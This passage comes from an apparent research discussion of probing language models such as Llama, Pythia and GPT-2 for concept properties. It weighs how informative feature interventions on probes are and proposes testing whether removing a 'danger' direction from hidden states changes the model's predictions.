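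No layer stood out for any relation. The information was spread widely around the middle of the network, and the best layer varied between relations and models. In the much smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models, the probes were less accurate and the interventions had weak or unstable effects.

The large effects in Llama are changes in the probe's answer, not in anything the model writes, so they are less informative than they look. Diera and Scherp chose the features the probe weighted most heavily, so adding or removing them was bound to change its answer. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect, as expected, since they were not selected by weight. The results show how concentrated the probe's evidence is, and Diera and Scherp explicitly make no claim about the words the model predicts.

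Kozlowski and Boutyline moved words along scales such as soft–hard and measured the effect on the model's own ratings, which comes closer to testing whether models use the properties of concepts. A researcher could test a property from the norms in the same way, by removing the direction for danger from the hidden state of "tiger" and checking whether the probability of "is dangerous" falls while those of "has stripes" and "is an animal" stay the same. Removing the same direction from the hidden state of "knife" would show whether the model uses one direction for dangerous things in general or a separate one for dangerous animals.
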